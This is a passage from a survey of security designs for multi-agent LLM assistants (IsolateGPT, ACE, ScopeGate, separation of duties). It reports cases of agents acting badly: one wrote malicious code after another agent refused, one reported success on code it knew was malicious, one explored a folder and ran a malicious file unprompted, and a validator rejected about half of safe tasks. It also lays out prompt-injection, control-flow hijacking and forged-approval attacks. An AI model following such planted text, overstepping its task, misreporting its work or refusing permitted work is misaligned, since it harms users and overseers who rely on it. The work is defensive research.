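Applications can interfere with each other even when every developer is honest. In one case, a user books a doctor's appointment through Health Companion, giving her name and email address and mentioning recent heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma. Later she asks Travel Mate to book a flight to Paris. Travel Mate's description includes a request for any personal information the system has already recorded, without specifying which information it needs.

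VanillaGPT sent the travel application the user's medical history along with her name. It also booked first class, which she had not requested. She had asked the clinic for its most advanced service, and the model may have carried that preference over.

IsolateGPT's hub made the same mistake and proposed to share the same data. The user saw the data in the permission dialog and refused, which prevented the leak. Her refusal also blocked her name and email address, so Travel Mate reported that the booking was incomplete and prompted her for the details. A minimiser like AirGapAgent's, which decides field by field what to share, could have passed on the name and withheld the diagnosis.

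Isolation also prevented a different accident without the user's help. Creative Muse, a fiction-writing application, has an instruction to treat every request as a prompt for a story, while Symptom Solver has one to be factual. When a user with both installed said that she felt tired and had persistent pain, VanillaGPT tried to follow both instructions and mixed medical advice with a story about a mysterious entity called Fatigue. IsolateGPT ran only Symptom Solver, so Creative Muse's instruction did not affect the answer.

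### What the tests on GPT-4 measured

For a larger test, Wu, Roesner and colleagues took the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent and added 544 in which an application tries to steal data from the assistant's central memory. Both systems used an early version of GPT-4, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a conference talk, groups the results by type of attack.

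| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded in the shared system | Led to a permission dialog in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing another application | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Stealing another application's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Stealing data from the central memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The last two columns measure different things. In the shared system, 20.2% of attacks achieved their goal without anyone approving anything. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as asking the user, and every one of those dialogs carried a warning. Whether they succeeded depended on her answer. If users approve a share *a* of these requests, the attack success rate is at most

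7.6% × *a*.

The attack success rate is zero if users refuse every request and at most 7.6% if they approve every one, so the slides give IsolateGPT's results as ranges that start at zero. Even the upper limit is well below the 20.2% baseline, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on users' decisions. A model may be less likely to follow a planted instruction when it first has to request a function from elsewhere.

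This test contained only attacks, so although the warnings look perfect, it doesn't measure how often the hub would warn about a legitimate request that its planner had failed to anticipate.

The isolated assistant was as accurate as the one without isolation on 103 harmless requests. Both systems solved every task that used one application or several independently. When applications had to work together, both got 95% of the final answers right. But these tasks were neatly defined, like the typing and database exercises in f-secure's evaluation, and very different from exchanging long documents between a mailbox and a drive.

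IsolateGPT's main drawbacks were that it was slower and more expensive to run than VanillaGPT. It took less than 30% longer on 75.73% of the requests, but 42 of the 103 requests used no application. With one application, the average time rose from 32 to 39 seconds. When applications had to work together, it rose from 25 to 49 seconds, and with 10 to 13 applications it rose from 58 to 127 seconds. The last comparison rests on only two requests. The spokes' planning took 107 of the 127 seconds, partly because each spoke's model was shown every function in the system. Reusing spokes that are already running and showing each one fewer functions would probably save much of this time. On a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

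In the timing test, the software approved every permission request immediately, so the figures exclude the time a person needs to read the dialogs. In the security case studies, the user had to refuse the requests that carried warnings. A real user would have to tell the two kinds of request apart quickly, and neither test measured this.

### How often users refuse

Evidence from other systems suggests that many users would approve the wrong requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

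If IsolateGPT's users refused only 13.6% of the warned requests, up to 6.6% of the attacks would succeed. The comparison is rough because IsolateGPT's dialogs have a warning and the testers were not protecting their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Ordinary users seem more careful when there are fewer prompts, but they still approve many actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. About a third let the assistant read recent bank transactions, and the same share let it read private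 messages.

Standing rules reduced the number of dialogs but did not help users block excessive actions. Another group in Yan's study first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the first group. The comparison is not fully random because some later participants were all assigned to this group, and none of the seven excessive actions came from an attacker. Still, the result suggests that users who have written rules may be less careful when a dialog appears.

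Users also need to be able to withdraw permissions easily. Wu, Roesner and colleagues write that IsolateGPT users can revoke a permanent permission at any time. However, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, lists IsolateGPT among those that allow changes only between sessions. If so, a careless approval could stay in force for hours in an all-day session.

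Asking the user to approve the plan rather than each message might make better use of their attention. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because the plans are poor rather than unsafe. Still, IsolateGPT already makes a plan before it runs any application, and if the user approved that plan, they could reasonably let the hub refuse anything outside it.

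### Predicting the user's answer

Another way to reduce the number of dialogs is to predict what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which several of IsolateGPT's designers co-wrote, reports an online study with 205 participants. They had to imagine they were training a personal assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, they chose whether to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

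The predictor combines two methods. A language model receives the user's earlier decisions, age group, other background and attitudes to privacy, and judges the new request. A second program finds users who made similar decisions and infers what this user would do, much as an online shop recommends products. Its most confident predictions go into the language model's prompt as extra examples.

| Setting | Accuracy | Share of requests it decides |
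|---|---|---|
| All requests | 85.1% | 100% |
| Only high-confidence predictions | 94.4% | 25.9% |
| No earlier decisions by this user | 66.9% | 100% |
| Decisions from one to four earlier requests | 77.7% | 100% |

The high-confidence setting still leaves about three quarters of the decisions to the user. When the predictor decided every request, it granted 15.2% of those the user would have refused.

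A program that approved every request would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were approvals. Without a history, the predictor was slightly less accurate than that, though it refused most of the requests that users wanted refused. The test also included only "always" and "never" answers. It left out requests that people wanted to decide on again next time, which are probably the hardest to predict.

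More fundamentally, users' own decisions about sharing data are not a reliable standard. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A predictor that learns from such decisions will learn to overshare. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) found a similar problem in 14,682 decisions by smartphone users. Giving a model a person's stated preferences made it agree with that person more often, but it could make less safe decisions if it followed those preferences strictly.

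A predictor of user preferences may also fail to detect an attack. A user who often emails files from her drive has probably approved many exchanges between the two applications, and an exchange caused by a planted instruction can look identical to them. The predictor does receive the user's current request, which may help it reject access to the drive when the user only wants a summary. Wu, Yang and colleagues did not build the software that would enforce the predictor's decisions. They suggest combining the predictor with designs that restrict the flow of data, such as IsolateGPT, and leaving uncertain cases to the user.

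### Where to draw the boundaries

An attack that stays inside one application does not trigger the dialog shown for exchanges between applications. Wu, Roesner and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of scope. For example, a planted instruction can make the email spoke misreport a message or search the rest of the mailbox, without any exchange for the hub to check. The user would still have to approve an outgoing email. Because a spoke keeps its memory between requests, the instruction could also affect later work in the same application.

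How much an attacker gains this way depends on where the designer draws the boundaries between agents. An application is a convenient unit because it usually has one developer, one account and one store of data. But a designer can also give each isolated agent one function, such as reading or sending, or create a new agent for each task.

| One isolated agent per | What it holds in the email and drive example | What an attacker who controls it can reach |
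|---|---|---|
| Application | All the email tools and the mailbox | The whole mailbox, and a tool for sending its contents out |
| Function | The tools for reading mail and files | Mail and files together, but no tool for sending them |
| Task | The tools and data for the current request | Whatever this request needs, for as long as the task lasts |

A calculator gives an agent access to very little, while a web browser can reach the user's bank, mailbox and employer. Giving the browser its own agent doesn't separate those sites from one another. One answer is to put the boundary at the network. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that controls web requests rather than clicks, as COBRA does.

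Splitting by function protects against the attack that per-application isolation doesn't stop, because an agent that can read mail but not send it can't forward the mailbox to a stranger. However, a reading agent that serves every application combines data that IsolateGPT would keep separate. To answer an email, it also has to pass text to the sending agent, and that text may contain the stranger's instructions. The same problem arises between a processor and a planner.

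Splitting by task resembles how an operating system separates programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that two programs in the same script can't read each other's memory, whereas tools that an agent calls in sequence share one context. None of the agents it examined had a deliberate policy for separating tools. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), some coding agents, such as Codex, do separate tasks by running each in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files and restricted network access.

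Using a separate agent for each task, as in AgentSandbox, keeps a planted instruction out of later tasks unless something saves it to shared memory, but it offers less protection within a task. If the user asks the assistant to find the file a colleague wants and email it to him, one agent needs to read mail, open the drive and send a message. An instruction planted in the colleague's email could make the agent misuse all three abilities, and the tax return attack would again work without a request to another agent.

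A designer can combine two kinds of boundary. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving each agent a role with a fixed set of permissions, and then limiting it further to the tools that the current step needs. If *R* is the set of tools the role allows and *S* the set the step needs, the agent may use only

*R* ∩ *S*,

the tools that appear in both. An email agent's role might include reading, sending and deleting. While it summarises the morning's messages, it would have only the tool for reading. The stranger's message could then make it write a false summary, but not forward the last ten emails. This works only if something other than the exposed agent chooses *S*, and does so before that agent reads the message. A request such as "reply to everything urgent" still needs reading and sending together.

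Smaller compartments also mean more exchanges between them. An assistant with 5 isolated agents has 10 pairs that might need permission to work together, and one with 20 has 190. In IsolateGPT, each added spoke required another round of planning.

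## How attacks cross between isolated agents

Isolated agents have to exchange data to be useful. An email agent can't attach a report unless a drive agent sends it, and a user can't compare two fares until some component brings them together. An attacker who controls one agent could use any such exchange to reach another. How well horizontal separation works therefore depends on what data the agents exchange and which components read it.

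### The confused deputy

An old way around access controls is to get a more privileged program to do something you aren't allowed to do yourself. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

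The compiler was a confused deputy, a component that someone else causes to misuse its authority. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using to open a file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

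Hardy preferred capabilities. In Hardy's sense, a capability is a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it, unlike the capabilities in CaMeL, which are tags attached to values. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, and knowing the file's name would not help.

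*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a person or component and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a target for a user when

(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and an agent with access to the personnel database supplies them. The agent should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

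That remedy doesn't stop the tax return attack. When the email agent requests the tax return from the drive agent, the user's permissions allow it, because it is her tax return. The stranger who wrote the email has no right to it, but nothing in the request shows that it came from him. Hardy's compiler opened each file for a known purpose, but an email agent's model reads the user's request and the stranger's message in one context and can't reliably separate them.

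A mediator could still use Hardy's solution. If the user asks to send the annual report, the mediator gives the email agent a reference to that one file and no way to name another. If she asks for a summary of her mail, it gives the agent no file reference. But if she asks the assistant to send a colleague whatever file he wants, the choice of file depends on the colleague's email, so the mediator can't set it in advance.

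### Three attacks on IsolateGPT

*ACE* demonstrates three attacks on IsolateGPT, whose hub mediates between its applications. All three use a request to compare fares from Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and Quick Ride is the hostile application.

| What the user got | Untrusted text | Trusted component that read it | Rule that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague technical error and no fares | Quick Ride's output | The model that chooses which application runs next | Fix the calls before any application runs, and don't let one failure cancel the others |
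| Quick Ride's normal fare and an inflated one for Metro Hail | Quick Ride's output | The model that writes the answer | Accept only a number from each application, and have code display it under that application's name |
| Quick Ride's fare alone | Quick Ride's description | The planner | Judge each application separately, so that its description can't affect a rival's selection |

In the attack that produced the error, Quick Ride returned a false warning about fare applications in general. The model then stopped without calling Metro Hail, which was working normally.

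The inflated fare is more surprising, because Wu, Roesner and colleagues had tested a similar attack and found that it failed. Their test put the hostile instruction in Quick Ride's description, which isolation confined. *ACE* put it in Quick Ride's output, which isolation did not confine. Quick Ride's spoke repeated the instruction word for word, and the model that wrote the answer followed it.

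The attack that excluded Metro Hail breaks an assumption of IsolateGPT's design, because it depends on a hostile description reaching the planner. IsolateGPT's designers assume that reviewers have vetted the descriptions, and the conference slides by Wu, Roesner and colleagues show the planner receiving "sanitized tool info". The attacks through outputs are a more serious criticism, since IsolateGPT is supposed to stop a compromised application from affecting others. The design relies on the user to catch injected text that passes between spokes, but *ACE* doesn't mention permission dialogs in its account of the attacks, so it is unclear whether an attentive user would have had the chance to catch it.

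These are demonstrations on one chosen request, and *ACE* gives no success rates for them. None of them stole data or made another application act. They misled the user, which could still make money for a dishonest developer. *ACE* also says that IsolateGPT's design protects the plan only if descriptions are trustworthy, and describes its protection of private data as "user-guided".

### Is there a model in the hub?

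Wu, Roesner and colleagues describe the hub's operator as ordinary code, but *ACE* describes the hub as containing an "execution manager" with its own language model. This model receives the planner's list of applications, chooses which to call, reads the output and decides what to do next.

The published code fits the first description better. LlamaIndex's *Secgpt* documents a version of IsolateGPT, under its earlier name, built for the LlamaIndex framework. In that version, the hub passes a language model to its planner but not to its operator. Ecosyste.ms' *SecGPT (aka IsolateGPT)* has a copy of the original project's file list, which includes an operator and a planner for the hub but nothing called an execution manager.

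*ACE*'s execution manager is most likely the spoke that has a model but no application. That spoke compares the fares, so its model reads raw output. Neither paper confirms this, but it would explain both the early stop and the false fare.

The model's location affects how much damage an attacker can do. A hijacked model inside the hub could misdirect any exchange, whereas one in a separate spoke could give a false answer or fail to call an application but would still have to go through the operator and the user to get anything else. On this reading, the attacks show that moving text with ordinary code gives little protection if a model reads the text at the other end and the user trusts its answer. They don't show that an application can take over the hub.

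The LlamaIndex version also has a slower route into the planner. The hub saves each final answer in the conversation history and gives that history to the planner with the next request, so any text from a hostile application in an answer reaches the planner one request later. *ACE* did not test this route, and reviewing application descriptions would not close it.

### When one agent's report redirects the others

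In many multi-agent systems, an orchestrator, usually a language model, assigns work to specialised agents and reacts to their reports without asking the user. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how a false report can redirect such a system, which the paper calls control-flow hijacking.

Suppose the user asks to see what is in a file, and the file contains a fake error message in which an attacker claims that it can only be read by running it as a program. The file agent reports this error to the orchestrator, which tells the code agent to run the file. The program then gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The file agent only passed on what it read, but the orchestrator treated the attacker's text as a trusted agent's account of what went wrong. Training the orchestrator to ignore errors would not be a good solution,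 because much of its usefulness comes from trying another approach after an error.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI ran only with the OpenAI models. In the main test, a web page was designed to make the system download a file and run the attacker's program. The table gives the share of trials in which the program ran, averaged over models. For comparison, it also gives results for earlier prompt injection templates and for direct requests from the user to do the same thing.

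| System | False error on a web page | Earlier injection templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

(Some of these averages are lower than the simple means of the paper's per-model results, which range from about 49% to 77%.)

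GPT-4o never ran the program when the user asked it to directly, but the attack through the web page succeeded against it in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the system. Running the agents in a fixed order did not help, because each agent could still read the others' reports and choose its own action when its turn came. To protect against this attack, a plan has to fix the agents' actions as well as their order.

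One agent's refusal was not enough to protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning people not to run it. Another agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted in the code that it was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the agent to run it.

These systems had no mediator like IsolateGPT's, and Triedman and colleagues did not test defences. A mediator could replace free-text status reports with a few predefined messages, as Kim and colleagues suggest for PFI. The file agent could then report a failure but could not pass on the suggestion to run the file. The attacker could still make the task fail, and the orchestrator would lose any genuine advice in the error message.

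The models in these tests are old, but attacks presented as part of the user's task still work on some newer ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares crude planted instructions with ones that describe the harmful call as a step the task requires. GLM-4.7 attempted the call in 28.3% of trials with the crude instructions and in 100% with the second kind. Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%, but the rate for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish.

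The average rate for attacks of this kind was 18.9% for 15 flagship models and 60.3% for 12 cheaper ones. These are attempts by single agents in a sandbox, so they don't measure how often an attack would cross between agents. Still, running some isolated agents on cheaper models to save money probably makes those agents easier to take over.

### Forged approvals and shared files

Agents can also affect each other through shared stored data, without exchanging messages. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system whose four components share a record of the task. A supervisor, which is ordinary code, runs the other three in order. A researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out on a database of emails. Of the 60 test tasks, 24 were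 unsafe.

In one attack, the validator wrote a forged approval into the shared record. Safin and colleagues simulated this by replacing the validator with a program, so the test doesn't measure how easily a model would be compromised. The executor carried out every unsafe action when it relied on the forged approvals alone, and none when it also had to check each action against a separate policy.

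The executor normally required both permission under the policy and a cryptographic signature tied to the task. When each check was tested alone against an attacker who had the signing key, the signature was no better than no defence, while the policy blocked every unsafe action. This matters for isolated agents because a compromised agent that signs its own messages already has a valid key, and its signature proves where a request came from but not that the request is allowed.

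In a second attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The validator, this time a real model, approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without the other defences. But it also rejected about half of the safe ones, apparently because the forged approval made them look suspicious. An outsider could therefore stop an assistant from doing legitimate work even when the validator blocks every harmful action.

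Adding a model call to remove such claims before the validator read them cut these false rejections from 49.1% to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped those. The policy's perfect results should be read with some caution because, in the main tests, the policy was a copy of the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe. A second policy, written without the labels, gave the same protection, but the same researchers wrote it, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

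Files are the most ordinary kind of shared data. In 2025, security researchers reported that coding agents on the same computer could change each other's settings through the file system. If one agent follows a planted instruction and edits another's settings file, the second agent may later start with fewer restrictions. The agents exchange no messages, so a mediator that inspects only messages would miss the attack.

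This can also happen without an attack on the current task. In one of Triedman and colleagues' runs, the user asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file. After finishing, the system explored the folder on its own, found a malicious file left there for another test, and ran it. Separate contexts don't prevent this if the agents can access the same folders. Each agent needs its own storage, and its settings should be stored where no agent can change them.

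### What the mediator has to enforce

A mediator has to limit what each exchange can do, and those limits must not depend on text that an isolated agent produces. Checking a message's format is not enough, because in IsolateGPT a request for the tax return has the same format as a request for the annual report, and the user has to notice the difference.

Mellafe Zuvic found a similar gap in the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. By default, the toolkits restrict which tools an agent can call but don't check whether the values in a call are authorised. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The attacker's account number was valid, so a format check would not have blocked the change.

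Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools. It rejects any tool that isn't on its list, any restricted argument whose value isn't on an approved list, and any payment above a ceiling. It also requires a key that prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because that value doesn't count as greater than the ceiling, so even a mediator made of ordinary code needs testing by people who are trying to break it.

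ScopeGate's limits must never depend on a model's output, even indirectly. This is practical for a merchant with one payout account but much harder for a personal assistant, because the right recipient and file change with every request, and interpreting the request usually takes a model. The closest alternative is to have a trusted model set the limits before any agent reads untrusted text, as in COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues' system for agents that operate websites and call tools. IsolateGPT's planner comes close to this, but it also reads application descriptions and the conversation history.

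The limits then have to stay attached to the request as it passes between agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every agent's authority in such a chain be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a human. Given Safin and colleagues' result, the grant should also state what it permits, such as fetching one named file for one request. The drive agent's software could then refuse to release the tax return, however plausible the email agent's request, because no grant would cover it.

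Such a mediator would still allow harm through exchanges that the user authorised. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for limiting delegated authority, cites earlier work on an attack called OMNI-LEAK as evidence that access control alone may not prevent leaks between agents. If the email agent is allowed to fetch the annual report and send it to John Doe, a compromised email agent could add private details from the mailbox to the covering message. The file and recipient would both be correct, so only a check on the message's content could catch the leak.

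## Designs that combine levels with per-application isolation

An agent system can separate privileges both horizontally and vertically. A horizontal design is also partly vertical if a mediator sets limits before any isolated agent runs, because the mediator has more authority than those agents. Kim and colleagues list both IsolateGPT and ACE as horizontal because each keeps applications in separate compartments. But IsolateGPT also has a hub above its spokes, and ACE passes every request through three components, "each with less capability than the previous one".

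| System | Ranked levels | Parallel parts |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | A hub above the spokes | One spoke per application |
| ACE | An abstract planner, a concrete planner and an executor | One container per application |
| L3M | A parent agent above the agents it starts | Agents with different permissions that exchange mail |

ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) comes from the Northeastern University team that demonstrated the three attacks on IsolateGPT. It assumes a stronger attacker than IsolateGPT and f-secure, which both trust application descriptions. ACE's attacker is a hostile developer who controls everything about an application, including its description and its declared inputs and outputs.

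### Planning with invented applications

The abstract planner reads the user's request and, optionally, a short description of the environment from a trusted source. It receives no information about which applications the user has installed, so no application's description can influence it.

The planner makes two model calls. In the first, it invents the applications that the request seems to need. Each of these abstract applications has a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output, but no code behind it. In the second call, it writes a program that uses them. If the user asks for a summary of file.txt, the program might be:

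```python
def main():
    text: str = DocumentLoader(filename="file.txt")
    summary: str = TextSummarizer(text=text)
    display(summary)
    return summary
```

The program is written in a restricted form of Python. It can contain conditions and simple loops, but not lists, dictionaries or functions that run text as code, and every variable needs a declared type. These restrictions make the program easier for software to check before it runs.

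Hu and colleagues write a plan of this kind as

*P* = *π*(*T*, ∅, ∅),

where *T* is the trusted material. The first ∅ means that the planner sees no untrusted text, and the second that it has no record of earlier actions. ACE is stricter here than f-secure, whose planner writes one step at a time and can read trusted results in between.

### Matching the plan to installed applications

The concrete planner replaces each abstract application with an installed one. Software first discards installed applications whose descriptions differ too much in meaning from the abstract application's. A model then determines whether each remaining candidate can perform the required function, and supplies an adapter if the inputs or outputs don't match. In the example, a disk application might match `DocumentLoader` and a summarising application might match `TextSummarizer`. An email application would match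 neither, so it would not be used.

The matching model must read untrusted descriptions, so ACE limits the damage by having it judge each pair separately. If Quick Ride's description contains an order to ignore Metro Hail, the model reads that order only while deciding about Quick Ride. A description can still exaggerate what its own application can do, but the most its developer gains is a place in a plan that already called for something similar.

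Several combinations of applications may fit the same plan. The 2025 preprint of *ACE* describes how the system then chooses the one that needs less access to the computer. Let *R*(*X*) be the set of privileges that the applications in plan *X* need between them, such as network or file access. ACE prefers plan *Y* to plan *X* only if

*R*(*Y*) ⊊ *R*(*X*),

meaning that *Y* needs some of the privileges *X* needs and no others. A plan that needs the network and files therefore beats one that needs the network, files and system control. If one plan needs only the network and another only files, ACE has no preference and picks at random. A hostile developer could win this comparison by requesting very little. The application would then run with very little access, but it would still receive whatever data the plan passed to it.

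### Blocking the bank details

Before any application runs, ACE checks where the plan could send data. Each application has a clearance, which is the set of categories of data it may receive, such as medical, financial or personal. For a call *y* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), the check requires

label(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ label(*x*ₙ) ⊆ clearance(*f*)

and then sets label(*y*) = clearance(*f*), on the pessimistic assumption that the output may contain anything the application has clearance for. The user labels the request as well, and its label carries over to all the data in the plan.

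*ACE* gives an example in which a plan loads the user's bank details and emails them:

```python
def main():
    details: str = load_bank_details()
    send_email(content=details)
```

Suppose the banking application has the clearance {financial} and the email application has {personal}. After the first line, `details` has the label {financial}. The second line would require {financial} ⊆ {personal}, which is false, so ACE rejects this combination of applications. It runs the plan only if it finds another combination that passes, for example one whose email application has clearance for financial data. Otherwise it stops with an error message.

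Some leaks are less direct. A loop might send an empty variable on its first pass, load the bank details into it, and send them on its second pass. ACE finds this leak because it repeats its analysis of a loop until the labels stop changing. A condition can also leak information. If a program sets a variable to one value when a secret begins with 0 and to another value when it doesn't, the variable reveals something about the secret without copying it. ACE therefore adds the secret's label to the variable in both branches. CaMeL's interpreter missed some dependencies of this kind because it follows only the branch that runs.

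The check depends on the user's labels. According to the preprint, ACE won't detect a leak from a source of data that the user fails to label correctly. The labels are also coarse, because they apply to whole applications rather than to individual documents. A drive that holds both a tax return and an annual report has one clearance, so an email application that is allowed to receive the report is allowed to receive the tax return too. ACE also comes with no formal guarantee that the check catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complex to analyse fully.

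### Running each application in a container

The executor is ordinary code. One process runs the plan inside a container, an isolated environment with only the access it is given. This process cannot open files or call applications itself. When the plan reaches an application call, the process sends a request to the orchestrator, which starts the application in its own container with only the privileges it needs. The orchestrator checks the type of the output and passes it back. Applications cannot contact each other directly.

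ACE's executor has some gaps. The design does not address attacks that break out of a container. The orchestrator also doesn't track progress through the plan, so if an attacker took over the process that runs the plan, the orchestrator could not distinguish requests that belonged to the plan from those that didn't.

This combination would stop both versions of the attack on the email and drive assistant. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the plan fetches the mail and summarises it. The stranger's paragraph reaches the summarising application, which can only return text. Nothing in the plan opens the drive, so the tax return is safe. An instruction to forward the user's last ten emails would also fail, even though the same application reads and sends mail, because the plan contains no call that sends anything. ACE controls what the plan passes to an application, but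 not what a hostile email application does with a mailbox it already holds.

### What the tests found

In tests by ACE's designers, none of the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent caused an attacker's application to run, whichever models did the planning. This result, like f-secure's on the same attacks, almost follows from the design, because by the time an application returns the planted instruction, the plan is complete and no model is choosing calls.

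The choice of model strongly affected how often ACE did what the user wanted. The best pair of models succeeded 75.2% of the time in the preprint and 85.3% in the version published at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

| Models | Found a suitable application (NDSS) | Then ran without error (NDSS) | Overall (NDSS) | Overall (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o for the abstract planner, o3-mini for the concrete planner | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% | 75.2% |
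| GPT-4o for both | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B for both | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% | 67.8% |

The later version added the trusted description of the environment, which may explain part of the improvement with GPT-4o. Nearly all the remaining failures with GPT-4o happened because the concrete planner found no suitable match for an invented application. These failures result from hiding the installed applications from the abstract planner, and CaMeL avoids them by trusting tool descriptions. The percentages also somewhat overstate ACE's performance, because InjecAgent's applications are simple simulations, so the test checks that the right one ran, not that the user got a correct answer.

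ACE called an attacker's application in three of 2,000 trials on Agent Security Bench, another collection of simulated attacks. None of the three calls resulted from a planted instruction. In one, the user asked about the risks of an investment, and ACE called an attacker's tool because its ordinary description of market analysis fit the request. ACE's designers don't count these calls as security failures, because the tool suited the task. But a hostile developer could also use an honest-looking description to get an application into a plan, and ACE would then rely on clearances and containers to limit the harm.

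A third test used the typing and database exercises from f-secure's evaluation. With GPT-4.1, ACE got 95.0% of the typing tasks right with one tool and 80.0% with 26 tools, and it answered 85.7% of the database questions correctly. To answer whether Bob and Alice live in the same city, the plan looked up each person's record, then each location, then each city, and ordinary code compared the two city names. A fixed plan suits this kind of task because the planner can write every step before any answers come back. f-secure scored 95.2% on the database questions, but its planner could read all the results. The percentages fit a set of 21 questions, so the gap may be only two.

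ACE becomes slower and more expensive as more applications are installed, because a model may have to judge every pairing of an invented application with an installed one. With GPT-4.1, the average typing task took 12 seconds and cost $0.01 with one tool, and took 21 seconds and cost $0.27 with 26 tools. *ACE* compares these times with 127 seconds for IsolateGPT with up to 13 applications, but IsolateGPT ran on an early version of GPT-4, so the designs probably account for only part of the difference.

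### Tasks that a fixed plan rules out

The ACE preprint attributes the system's security to no model ever reading an application's output. The NDSS version claims only that no model uses the output to decide what runs next. This is more accurate, because an application that summarises a file will usually contain a model that reads it. Like the processor in the Dual LLM pattern, that model can be made to write a false summary but cannot call anything else.

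ACE has no processor of its own, so it can interpret free text only if the user has installed an application for that purpose. Even then, the plan can use the result only in ways the planner wrote in advance. For example, the plan can compare an extracted amount with a limit and choose between two branches, but it can't carry out whatever an email asks for, or read an error message and try a different repair.

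ACE also handles only one request at a time. In a conversation, the user might follow a summary with "reply to the second one", and the planner would need some information about the earlier result. If that result were added to the planner's context, a hostile application's text could reach the planner on the next request, as it can in IsolateGPT. A safer extension would let the planner refer to earlier results by name without having their contents in its context. The ACE paper leaves conversations, and groups of applications that belong together, to future work.

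### Separating the proposal from the approval

ACE protects the choice of actions by controlling what the planner reads. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, assumes that this has already failed and that an attacker fully controls what the agent proposes. The design then splits the authority to act, so that no component can both propose a sensitive action and approve it. (*Parallax* (2026) makes a similar split between a process that has a model but no tools and one that has tools but no model.)

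Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate written in ordinary code allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs what the gate has approved, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. The agent can submit an action as a form, choosing from a fixed list of operations and giving full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command whose purpose may be disguised.

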